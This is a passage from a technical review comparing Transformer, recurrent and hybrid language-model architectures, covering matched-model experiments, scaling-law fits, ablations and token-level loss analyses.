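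If a program sets a total to 3, adds 5 and then doubles it, changing the total at any of the three steps changes the result, so the share of steps that affect the result is 100%. If a program instead sets x to 3, then to 5, then to 7, and returns x, only the last value matters and the share is a third. On this measure, CruxEval programs with shares near 100% resemble StateBench problems with self-reference or swaps.

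Besides the shortness of the programs, the inference that periodic tracking matters for code has another weakness. The link between sensitivity and periodic states holds for systems with finitely many states, but Python variables can hold numbers of any size. A program that adds up a long list has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any number changes the total. But the total never wraps around, and attention can compute it from the average and the length. The CruxEval measure gives such a program the same score as one that computes parity.

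The analysis shows that the answer often depends on most of the intermediate values, so a model cannot always find it by looking up a single line. It doesn't measure how often those values come from swaps or wrap-around counters, the updates that cause Transformers the most trouble. The paper leaves open where periodic states arise in natural data and how much they contribute to differences between architectures.

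*LEAPS* provides some indirect evidence on the same question. In one of its tasks, a model receives the files of a real software project and a series of later changes, and must produce a few lines of the final code. If the ability to follow swaps were central to this kind of work, models that did well on the cup task should also do well on the code task. Across 23 models, however, cup scores correlated only weakly with scores on every other task, including this one. Code scores correlated more strongly with scores on predicting chess moves and forecasting events. But many models scored close to chance on the cup task, and the small differences between their scores would keep any correlation low.

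## Matched language models

In a matched comparison, researchers isolate the effect of architecture by training two language models on the same text in the same way. The models differ only in the layers that move information between positions.

### Why older recurrent networks fell behind

In an early comparison, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, where the models had more preceding text to use. *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2023) compared attention with newer alternatives. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill et al.) summarises it as arguing that recall accounts for most of the gap in loss between linear RNNs and Transformers.

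An LSTM has little room for recall because its state is a single vector, whereas newer layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet (GDN) store a whole matrix. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, tested whether this explains the older results. They designed a layer that keeps the nonlinear update of an older recurrent network but gives it a matrix H as its state:

$$Z_t=\tanh\big(H_{t-1}W+k_tv_t^{\top}\big),\qquad H_t=f_tH_{t-1}+(1-f_t)Z_t$$

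The key k_t, the value v_t and the forget gate f_t depend only on the current token. W is a matrix of learned weights, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The layer keeps its old state unchanged when f_t is 1 and replaces it entirely when f_t is 0.

They trained four versions with about 410 million parameters each. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| State | Forget gate | Numbers in the state | Perplexity |
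|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | no | 1,360 | 33.45 |
| Vector | yes | 1,360 | 26.95 |
| Matrix | no | 86,016 | 26.41 |
| Matrix | yes | 86,016 | 22.97 |

Either change alone removes about seven points, and the two together remove more than ten. In another experiment, the researchers quadrupled the size of the matrix without adding parameters. Perplexity fell from 24.24 to 22.97, and average accuracy on six recall tests rose from 20% to 26%.

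A Transformer of the same size scored 23.32, and a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, scored 25.80. The poor record of LSTMs is therefore weak evidence against recurrent layers with large states, at least on average loss. On the six recall tests, however, the pure matrix model averaged 27% and the Transformer 35%.

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 at seven billion parameters

The largest matched comparison starts from Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer. A quarter of its layers use full attention, and the rest use sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with GDN layers that have negative eigenvalues and trained the new model on up to six trillion tokens.

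GDN layers contain more parameters than attention layers of the same width. To compensate, the researchers removed two of the 32 heads in each layer and narrowed the model. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and trained slightly faster in early benchmarks.

The match isn't exact. The hybrid was trained with a different learning rate schedule and on an improved data mix that Ai2 had made for a larger Olmo 3 model. Merrill and colleagues report that preliminary runs with the original mix showed similar trends early in training. The data is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but it could still explain part of it.

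The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer tokens, and on six other benchmarks with 19% to 58% fewer.

These savings are large because loss falls very slowly at this stage of training. Doubling the data from six trillion tokens to twelve would lower the loss by only about 0.02 nats per token, according to the scaling law the researchers fitted to smaller Transformers. The two finished models had losses of 2.17 and 2.14, averaged over 11 collections of text. This gap of 0.03 means the hybrid gives the true next token about 3% more probability on average, an improvement that is hard to notice in any one sentence but would take much more data to achieve.

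Benchmark scores after pretraining were mixed. The hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but behind in code (17.1 against 19.6) and on questions with free-form answers. Both models then went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, after which the hybrid led in all five areas. Its lead was largest on factual multiple-choice questions. It scored 43.1 against 36.6 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but its lead in code was much smaller, at 32.9 against 32.1.

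This pattern is hard to explain if better state tracking caused the improvement. Code should then have gained the most, because it is full of variables that change, whereas questions about history or medicine rarely require the model to follow a long series of updates.

The hybrid had a clearer lead on long texts. The table gives scores on RULER, a long-text recall test, at different input lengths, after the models were trained further on long documents. YaRN and DroPE both prepare a model for longer inputs, YaRN by rescaling the rotary position codes and DroPE by removing them.

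| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 with YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens reflects both a new architecture and a new treatment of positions. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6.0 points. Merrill and colleagues suggest that DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers already carry information about order.

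Both models have the same share of full-attention layers, so the hybrid's recurrent layers replace only short-range attention. This makes their improvement on a test of recall less surprising. At 4,000 tokens, where the sliding windows still cover the whole input, Olmo 3 scores higher. The hybrid scores higher only when the input is longer than a window. A Transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better than Olmo 3, but it would have needed more compute.

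Falcon Mamba, a recurrent model with no attention, does far worse on this test, scoring 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and 0.0 at 64,000. It has a similar number of parameters and was trained on a similar number of tokens, but its training data was different.

### The scaling law

Because the 7B models differ in more than architecture, Merrill and colleagues also ran a fully controlled study at smaller sizes. They trained Transformers, pure GDN models and hybrids at seven sizes from about 60 million to one billion parameters, on identical data. They measured each model's loss at five points in training, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and fitted the standard formula

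$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, while A and B measure how much having too few parameters and too little data, respectively, adds to the loss. Fitting all five constants at once leaves them too uncertain for a useful comparison, so the researchers set both exponents to 0.22 and refitted E, A and B.

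In this version, B is 83.7 for the hybrid, with a 95% interval from 80.2 to 87.1. For the Transformer it is 94.9, with an interval from 88.7 to 102.0. Because the exponent is small, a modest difference in B corresponds to a large difference in data. With everything else equal, the Transformer would need

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx 1.8$$

times as many tokens to reduce the data term to the same size.

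But this fit also gives the Transformer a slightly lower E, 1.569 against 1.597, although the intervals overlap. At seven billion parameters and six trillion tokens, that difference almost cancels the effect of the hybrid's lower B, and the formula predicts a loss of about 2.2 for both architectures. The version with free exponents does predict an advantage for the hybrid, with a loss of 2.14 against the Transformer's 2.16, close to the losses of the actual 7B models.

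Projections to larger budgets are also uncertain. At 10^20 operations of training compute, the hybrid's estimated advantage is between 0.04 and 0.10 nats. At 10^22 operations, the fit projects losses of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the Transformer, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the Transformer's. The paper projects that a 70B hybrid would need 1.9 times fewer tokens than a Transformer of the same size, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.8.

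In these projections, pure GDN needs more data than the Transformer to reach the target loss at one billion parameters, but at 70 billion the Transformer needs 1.7 times as much data as pure GDN. However, average loss can improve while recall remains poor, so it is a lenient measure for a pure recurrent model.

### Removing negative eigenvalues

The scaling study shows that something in the GDN hybrid helps, but it doesn't identify which part. To find out, Merrill and colleagues trained variants that each changed one part of the design, then measured their loss in bits per byte on mathematics, code and question-answering problems. The table shows results for the largest models, which have nominally one billion parameters and were trained on 160 tokens per parameter.

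| Model | Layers with attention | Parameters (millions) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 1,279 | 0.682 |
| Pure GDN | 0% | 1,549 | 0.677 |
| Pure GDN without negative eigenvalues | 0% | 1,549 | 0.674 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 0% | 1,423 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 25% | 1,387 | 0.698 |
| GDN hybrid | 25% | 1,482 | 0.669 |
| GDN hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 25% | 1,482 | 0.667 |

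Over a 100-byte answer, the gap between 0.682 and 0.669 bits per byte adds up to 1.3 bits, so the GDN hybrid gives the correct answer about 2.5 times as much probability as the Transformer. Removing negative eigenvalues raises the probability by a further 15%, but the researchers trained each model only once, and a 15% difference could easily be noise.

Removing negative eigenvalues did not hurt the hybrid's language modeling, even though it had cut the hybrid's accuracy from nearly perfect to 36% in the paper's synthetic test with 128 swaps. If hybrids modeled language better mainly because they can follow swaps, removing that ability should have eliminated much of their lead over the Transformer.

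The same holds at other sizes. Hybrids with negative eigenvalues were better at four of the seven sizes, and hybrids without them at three. Pure GDN models, which have no attention layers to compensate, were better without negative eigenvalues at six of the seven. Results were mixed even on code at one billion parameters, where removing negative eigenvalues improved the hybrid from 0.488 to 0.484 but worsened pure GDN from 0.485 to 0.492.

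At 370 million parameters, the hybrid scored 0.799 with negative eigenvalues and 0.828 without them. The 0.828 is an apparent exception that probably reflects an unlucky run, because a hybrid of the same size that lacked both negative eigenvalues and the output gate, a component that scales a layer's output, scored 0.795.

The ablation could still miss a benefit on rare tokens. Suppose negative eigenvalues reduced the loss by a full bit on every token that depends on a series of swaps. If such tokens made up 1% of the test text and a token is about four bytes long, the average would improve by only 0.0025 bits per byte, which is within the noise. The experiment is therefore evidence against swap tracking as an explanation for the average gain, but it doesn't prove that language models never track swaps.

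At first sight, the results for Mamba-2 fit the expressivity explanation better. In theory, Mamba-style layers have much the same state-tracking limits as Transformers. At one billion parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the Transformer, while every GDN hybrid did better. State size cannot explain this difference, because a GDN layer and a Mamba-2 layer both store 524,288 numbers in these models, by the dimensions given in the paper.

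However, the Mamba-2 hybrid also beat the Transformer at all six smaller sizes. With 760 million parameters, the Transformer scored 0.747, the Mamba-2 hybrid 0.732 and the GDN hybrid 0.717, where lower is better. A recurrent layer that is not supposed to be better at hard state tracking therefore achieved about half of the GDN hybrid's improvement over the Transformer.

Other choices mattered less. Hybrids with one, three or seven GDN layers per attention layer scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675. Placing most of the attention layers in the middle of the network gave 0.672. Removing the output gate from the standard hybrid gave 0.666, the best score at this size.

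### A theory linking expressivity to loss

Even without these ablations, it is not obvious why the ability to follow swaps should help a model answer exam questions. Merrill and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation that builds on the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which treats language modelling as a large collection of separate skills.

In the original model, each token depends on exactly one skill, which a language model either has or lacks. The k-th most common skill appears with a probability proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive constant. The language model learns the most common skills first, and each skill requires C parameters and T tokens that use it. Each new skill suddenly lowers the loss on a few tokens, but thousands of these drops add up to a smooth curve.

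Merrill and colleagues add three assumptions about expressivity:

- An architecture can express each skill with probability 1 − ε, regardless of how common the skill is.
- Learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ if the architecture can express the skill, and by a possibly smaller amount Δ′ if it cannot.
- A skill that the architecture cannot express may need more parameters (C′) and more examples (T′), because the model has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table.

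From these assumptions they derive a scaling law whose data coefficient is proportional to

$$B_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\,T^{a/(a+1)}+\varepsilon\,\Delta'\,T'^{\,a/(a+1)}$$

The law's exponents don't depend on ε. An architecture that can express more skills has a lower loss at every scale, as long as the skills an architecture can't express lower the loss less, or need more parameters and data, than the ones it can. It can also learn ordinary skills sooner, because it uses fewer parameters on poor approximations. In theory, better state tracking could therefore improve answers to questions that don't involve state tracking.

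The scaling study agrees with the theory on one point, since the fitted exponents do not clearly differ between architectures. Neither do E or A. The researchers conclude that the results best match a version of the theory in which inexpressible skills need more examples but no extra parameters, and the model eventually learns them fully. This conclusion is in some tension with their motivation for the third assumption, because a large lookup table should also take up parameters.

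We can also calculate how many skills would have to be out of reach. Suppose that the hybrid can express every skill, that Δ′ equals Δ, and that a/(a+1) is the fitted exponent of 0.22. The ratio of the two data coefficients is then

$$\frac{94.9}{83.7}=1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\left(\frac{T'}{T}\right)^{0.22}$$

| Extra examples needed for a skill the Transformer cannot express | Share of skills it cannot express |
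|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 20% |
| 100 times as many | 8% |
| 1,000 times as many | 4% |

The theory assumes that expressivity doesn't depend on how common a skill is, so these are also shares of tokens. If a skill outside the Transformer's reach takes ten times as many examples to learn, one token in five would have to depend on such a skill. That seems far too many if these skills are long chains of swaps. If hard state tracking is concentrated among rare skills, as one would expect, its effect on average loss should be smaller than the theory suggests.

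Merrill and colleagues call the theory a plausible conceptual explanation but warn against relying on its exact numbers, since it describes an idealised learner and not the actual training of a network. They add that their eigenvalue results may contradict it. GDN without negative eigenvalues should be less expressive than GDN with them, yet the two scale almost identically. They write that some other benefit of GDN could explain its advantage, or that GDN could be more expressive than Transformers even without negative eigenvalues.

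The second possibility has some support. The StateBench proofs show that GDN without negative eigenvalues can remember the latest value written to a variable at fixed precision, which is only partly true of soft-attention Transformers under similar limits. Real text constantly overwrites information, for instance when a character moves to another room or a programmer reassigns a variable. The ablation is therefore compatible with a milder version of the expressivity argument, based on overwriting instead of swaps. If this version is right, a layer that is good at overwriting but bad at swaps would keep most of the benefit. Nobody has yet isolated the ability to overwrite in a matched language model.

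### Explanations that do not depend on expressivity

Part of the gain in the ablation table may come from model size. All models at a given scale have the same width and number of layers, which leaves the largest hybrid with 16% more parameters than the Transformer. According to the Transformer's scaling law, that many extra parameters would lower its loss by about 0.02 nats per token. If a token is four bytes long, the hybrid's lead of 0.013 bits per byte is about 0.036 nats per token, so size could explain roughly half of it. The scaling-law fits avoid this problem by using the exact parameter counts, and the 7B models are nearly equal in size.

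Training stability is another possible explanation. Merrill and colleagues counted how often the size of the gradient, which determines the change to the weights at each step, jumped at least six standard deviations from its recent average. These spikes became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare and steady in the hybrid. Spikes can disrupt learning, so fewer of them might mean better use of the same data. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It comes from the 7B runs, which also differed in data and learning rate, either of which could affect the number of spikes.

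GDN layers also differ from the Transformer's attention layers in ways unrelated to long-distance recurrence. One difference is that GDN layers have a short convolution, which mixes each token's keys, queries and values with those of the three tokens before it. This could make common local patterns, such as the pieces of a long word, easier to learn. Mamba-2 layers have a similar convolution, which may help explain the Mamba-2 hybrid's lead over the Transformer at most sizes. The ablations removed the output gate but not the convolution, so the convolution's contribution is unknown.

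Finally, recurrent layers may help attention find the right information. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models, the attention layers look up earlier information, but the recurrent layers (which the paper calls linear attention) build the query that determines what to look up. If so, a hybrid could be better at recall than a Transformer even though attention does all the retrieving. A query such as "the room that Alice is in now" depends on a summary of recent events, which a recurrent layer can supply without following any swaps.

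### Matched comparisons by other groups

Mishra and colleagues also compared larger models, each with seven billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of them active per token. All the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The hybrids had one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average on six recall tests |
|---|---|---|
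| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5% |
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2% |
| GDN | 13.89 | 42.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8% |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9% |
| GDN hybrid | 13.51 | 51.4% |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 13.10 | 55.1% |
| M²RNN hybrid | 13.00 | 55.6% |

These results support the main finding of *Olmo Hybrid*, because all three hybrids beat both the Transformer and the corresponding pure recurrent model. They also show that a model can have good perplexity but poor recall. Pure GDN is well ahead of the Transformer on perplexity, but it scored 32% on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, while the Transformer scored 67%.

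The recurrent layers rank differently here, however. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the GDN hybrid on Wikipedia text, as it did in the 410-million-parameter models. Results on other measures were mixed. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the GDN hybrid had much lower perplexity than the Mamba-2 hybrid at 410 million parameters, but the two were level in the larger models. The GDN layers in these language models apparently lacked negative eigenvalues, but that is unlikely to explain the different ranking, since removing negative eigenvalues made so little difference in the Olmo experiments. GDN's advantage over Mamba-2, which Merrill and colleagues cite in support of their theory, may depend on details of the training setup.

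Mishra and colleagues credit the M²RNN hybrid's lead to its nonlinear update, which can do harder state tracking than Mamba-2 or ordinary GDN. Part of their evidence is that replacing a single GDN layer with an M²RNN layer lowered the GDN hybrid's perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07. State size can't explain this, because the M²RNN layer's state is about a third the size of the replaced layer's. But the same replacement in a Mamba-2 hybrid lowered perplexity only from 13.10 to 13.01. If expressivity were the main cause, the two hybrids should have improved by similar amounts, since neither starts with a nonlinear recurrent layer.

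The Transformer in this study also looks weak. Its perplexity was slightly worse than a GRU's, the reverse of the result at 410 million parameters and of the usual historical result. It scored 22% on SQuAD, compared with 40% for pure GDN, although attention should make it easy to find an answer in a supplied passage. The Transformer also used rotary position codes while the other models used none, so the models differed in more than layer type. A stronger Transformer could narrow the hybrids' lead considerably.

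The studies also differ in scale. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares hybrid models with pure recurrent models and a full Transformer. The hybrids use several kinds of recurrent layer, with 3 to 24 recurrent layers for each attention layer. The largest models have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Olmo Hybrid was trained on about 60 times as much data, which makes it more relevant to commercial models, but it is a single run with a single baseline.

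### Losses after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text, so it needs further training before it can act as an assistant. Merrill and colleagues applied much of the Olmo 3 recipe to the hybrid in three stages. The model learned first from long written solutions, then from answers without written reasoning, and finally from pairs of answers in which one was better than the other.

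| Test after the final stage | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 43.3 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 10.2 |

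The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell well behind on long mathematical problems. On AIME 2025, most of the gap appeared in the last stage of training. After the first stage, which used long solutions, Olmo 3 scored 57.6 and the hybrid 55.2. After the second, which discouraged written reasoning, both scored below 10, with the hybrid slightly ahead. The last stage, which used preference pairs, nearly tripled Olmo 3's score but raised the hybrid's only from 8.8 to 10.2.

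This suggests a problem with the training recipe more than a basic limit of the architecture. Merrill and colleagues note that the data came from a pipeline designed for Olmo 3, and that examples from the strongest teacher do not always help all student models equally. The two models were also trained slightly differently on long documents.

Numerical errors may also have contributed. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply when the researchers ran it with a common software optimisation that slightly changes the arithmetic. They suspect that small errors accumulate because each GDN update starts from the result of the previous one, whereas attention rereads the stored keys and values each time. Storing the recurrent state with 32-bit numbers brought the scores back to a similar level. A solution to a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, so such errors can grow over many updates.

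If stronger state tracking inside the layers led directly to better reasoning, it should have helped on these problems. However, a Transformer that writes out its steps needs it less. After the first stage, when both models could reason at length, the hybrid was still 5.6 points ahead on MMLU but slightly behind on all four mathematics tests.

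## Which tokens recurrent layers help to predict

Olmo Hybrid's average loss is about 0.03 nats lower than that of Olmo 3, the matching Transformer. The average doesn't show whether the hybrid gains a little on every token or a lot on a few. To find out, Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, ran both models on the same text and compared their losses one token at a time. The gap at token i is

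$$\Delta_i=\ell_i^{T}-\ell_i^{H}=\ln\frac{p_H(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{p_T(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, T and H are the Transformer and the hybrid, and p is the probability a model assigns to the actual token x_i given all earlier tokens. A positive gap means the hybrid predicted the token better. The text came from books, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Python programs, HTML web pages, and documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

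### Content words, brackets and repeated phrases

In prose, the hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 averaged 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.024 nats on function words, such as "the" and "of". A lead of 0.038 nats makes the probability of the right token about 1.04 times as high (e^0.038). If Olmo 3 assigns the right noun a probability of 20%, the hybrid would typically assign it 20.8%. Over 100 such tokens, the combined probability would be about 45 times as high.

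Content words are also rarer and harder to predict than function words, so they leave more room for improvement. To account for this, Li and Merrill fitted a regression to 62 million tokens, controlling for the kind of text, the token's difficulty and frequency, its position, and whether it repeated earlier text. The adjusted contrast was +0.0013 nats for content words and −0.0022 for function words, which reduced the difference between them from 0.014 nats to about 0.0035. The controls may remove part of a real effect, since a word that depends on an earlier event may be hard to predict for that reason. Either way, word type is a poor guide to individual tokens, because all the measured properties together explain only 0.2% of the variation in the gap.

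The hybrid's lead was also larger on opening brackets than on closing ones, as the table shows. Brackets here include HTML tags and similar markers.

| Text | Gap on opening minus gap on closing (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.068 | −0.021 to 0.158 |
| News | 0.077 | 0.038 to 0.116 |
| Wikipedia | 0.049 | 0.038 to 0.059 |
| Scientific papers | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| Python | 0.017 | 0.010 to 0.023 |
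| HTML | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| LaTeX | 0.064 | 0.057 to 0.071 |

Recurrent layers helped less with closing brackets than with opening brackets, which is awkward for the argument that formal weaknesses carry over to real text. Hahn proved that soft attention can end up close to guessing which bracket comes next on long inputs, so one might expect recurrent layers to help most with closing brackets. But brackets in ordinary text are rarely nested deeply, and attention can usually find the one that is still open.

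The lead almost disappeared on repeated phrases. It was 0.0025 nats when a token completed a sequence of five tokens that had already occurred in the text, compared with 0.0317 nats for all tokens in the same test. Attention can find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next, so recurrent layers help little with these tokens.

### Three controlled probes

Many factors affect each prediction in natural text, so Li and Merrill also wrote simple test passages with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a piece of information and the point where the model needs it.

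- For pronoun memory, a passage introduces a man and a woman with different roles, such as a pilot and a doctor. It later mentions one of the roles, and the model must choose between "he" and "she". The hybrid preferred the right pronoun by a larger margin and was usually more accurate.
- For entity tracking, two people of the same gender have different attributes, and the model must later name the person with a given attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the Transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances.
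- For closing a bracket, a passage opens a bracket or an HTML tag and closes it after some filler text. The Transformer had the lower loss at every distance.

All three probes require information from earlier in the text, so distance alone can't explain why which model does better varies across them. Li and Merrill interpret the results to mean that recurrence helps when the model has to maintain and use a hidden state.

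The entity-tracking probe is weak evidence for this because nothing in the passage changes after the introduction. If Anna has a red coat and Maria a blue one, the model only has to find the sentence about the blue coat and copy the name, a recall task that should suit a Transformer. Olmo 3's sliding windows can't explain its errors, since they cover 4,096 tokens and the longest distance was 1,024. A score below chance means the model systematically preferred the wrong name, which looks more like confusion between two similar sentences than an inability to update a state.

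The bracket probe also used a different score from the other two probes. It measured the total loss on the closing token, while they compared the right answer with one wrong answer. A model can do badly on total loss because it gives a high probability to the passage continuing, even if it correctly tracks which bracket is open.

### Equal averages with opposite strengths

Li and Merrill then compared three models with about one billion parameters each: a Transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent model made of Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers. Late in training, the Transformer and the pure recurrent model had roughly the same average loss. Li and Merrill also calculated the loss separately on two selections of tokens.

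One subset contained only the ten types of content word on which the 7B hybrid had its largest leads, excluding tokens that completed a repeated phrase. On this subset, the hybrid did best, the pure recurrent model came second and the Transformer came last. The largest gap between the Transformer and the hybrid was about 0.12 nats, twice the largest gap when all tokens were included.

The other selection kept only tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence in ordinary text. On these tokens, the recall limit raised the pure recurrent model's loss 0.10 to 0.20 nats above that of both models with attention, so those two models gave the right token 11% to 22% more probability.

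Such differences can easily cancel in an average. If a recurrent model's loss is 0.15 nats higher on repeated phrases and 0.05 nats lower on everything else, its average loss will match the Transformer's when a quarter of the tokens belong to repeated phrases. Li and Merrill recommend that developers comparing designs report these filtered losses alongside the average.

At seven billion parameters, the filter for content words is biased towards the hybrid. The researchers chose the ten word types because the finished 7B hybrid did well on them, so its gap was bound to be larger on those types (0.065 nats) than on all tokens (0.032 nats). The gap was also larger on those types at all 29 earlier checkpoints, which did not influence the choice, although checkpoints from one training run are not independent. The 1B models are a better check because they come from separate runs. Extra parameters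 may still have helped the recurrent models, since a pure GDN model of this nominal size had 21% more parameters than the Transformer in the *Olmo Hybrid* ablations.

### The discourse hypothesis

Li and Merrill say they do not know why recurrent layers help with content words, but they suggest that GDN layers may keep track of the discourse. In linguistics, the discourse is the situation that a text builds up, such as who is present, what has happened and who has what. Some theories treat the meaning of a sentence as an update to this record. For example, if the characters in a story pass a book around and Mary ends up with it, a model that has tracked the book can assign a higher probability to a mention of reading in the next sentence about Mary. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) says only that the advantage "perhaps is related to the state tracking capabilities"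 of recurrent layers.

A short mathematical argument accompanies the hypothesis. Suppose that a model knows which class the next token belongs to, such as nouns, but lacks some information about the text. If it makes the best use of the information it has, its extra loss D on tokens of that class satisfies

$$D\le\ln|V|$$

where |V| is the number of tokens in the class. The limit is 1.1 nats for a class of three words, such as "a", "an" and "the", and 9.2 nats for 10,000 nouns. Better information about the discourse can therefore reduce the loss much more on nouns than on articles. However, the measured gaps of 0.024 and 0.038 nats are far below both limits. The argument is consistent with the pattern but doesn't explain its size, and it applies to any kind of useful information, whether or not recurrent layers supply it.

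### Other explanations for the pattern

Content words may simply be where any better language model improves, since larger Transformers show a similar pattern without recurrence. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), which compares models' predictions with how long people take to read each word, the larger models were especially accurate on names, other nouns and adjectives, for example in predicting "Presley" after "Elvis". Larger models also predict rare words more accurately, according to *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024). A useful control would be a larger Transformer with the same average loss as the hybrid. If its gains fell on the same words, recurrence would not be needed to explain the pattern. This explanation doesn't cover the bracket probe, though, since a model that is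 better at everything should not do worse there.

Completing "Elvis" also takes knowledge rather than tracking. Allen-Zhu (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that linear RNNs store knowledge well in their weights. At eight billion parameters, GDN2, an improved version of GDN, scored 63.1 on the MMLU knowledge exam, compared with 60.6 for a Transformer trained on the same data. Olmo Hybrid's lead on knowledge tests fits this explanation well.

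A further possibility is that recurrent layers help mainly by mixing neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu tested this with Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of the current vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{j=0}^{3}w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in a vector has its own weight. These layers cannot carry information across a long text on their own, and they add at most 0.15% to a Transformer's parameters. The table gives perplexity for models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. GLA5 is a simpler linear RNN that, unlike GDN, adds new information to its state without correcting what is already there.

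| Model | Wikipedia text | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.60 | 4.60 |
| Transformer with Canon layers | 9.19 | 4.20 |
| GDN2 | 9.38 | 4.23 |
| GDN2 with Canon layers | 9.20 | 4.25 |
| GLA5 with Canon layers | 9.22 | 4.23 |

The Transformer with Canon layers did at least as well as GDN2 on both measures, and GLA5 and GDN2 scored almost the same when both had Canon layers. Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's more elaborate update may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens. The Canon Transformer also used rotary position codes on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the Canon layers may not account for all of its performance.

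This is a serious rival explanation for the Olmo results, because GDN layers include a short convolution that does a similar job, and Olmo 3's attention layers have no such convolution. But Allen-Zhu did not test hybrids or break the gains down by type of word, so we don't know whether Canon layers would produce the same pattern.

### Following characters and following swaps

Following a story is a different skill from computing parity or composing swaps, even if recurrent layers help with it. "Mary went to the kitchen" gives Mary's new location, so a reader needs only the latest sentence about where she is. In a series of swaps, no single sentence gives the answer, because each result depends on the previous one. Most tracking in prose therefore belongs with constants and overwriting in the StateBench hierarchy. As *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*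 (2026) points out, only StateBench's hardest level, which includes swaps, bears on the argument that Transformers are confined to TC0.

Transformers can often handle the simpler kind by looking things up. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied stories in which objects move between seven boxes. They trained simple classifiers to read the contents of the boxes from the internal vectors of CodeLlama-13B, a Transformer, just before it answered a question about one box. For that box, the classifiers were right nearly 90% of the time about whether a mentioned object was inside. They correctly identified which of the seven boxes held each mentioned object less than 30% of the time. The model gathered the relevant mentions in parallel once the question specified a box, rather than keeping a running record of every box.

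With this shortcut, the model handles a removal by marking the object's name as an unlikely answer in general, not just for the box it left. Tang and colleagues used this flaw to predict new kinds of error. A layer that updates a record as it reads might avoid such errors, so recurrence could still help with prose, though not because of the theorems about swaps.

Transformers already seem able to do most of the entity tracking that ordinary stories require. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested language models and 48 people on naturalistic stories. Models with 410 million parameters did as well as the people, and current models did far better.

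Prose can also be harder to track than swaps because, as Li and Merrill note, a text can keep introducing new people, objects and relations, whereas the standard swap task has five objects throughout. The record then has to grow with the text, which puts a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state at a disadvantage. On BabiLong, which hides short stories about people and objects in long texts, Allen-Zhu's 8B Transformer scored 51.3 and GDN2 scored 42.7. The scores are noisy and the test also requires recall, but they don't suggest that recurrence alone is better at following characters.

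### The same pattern with Mamba-2

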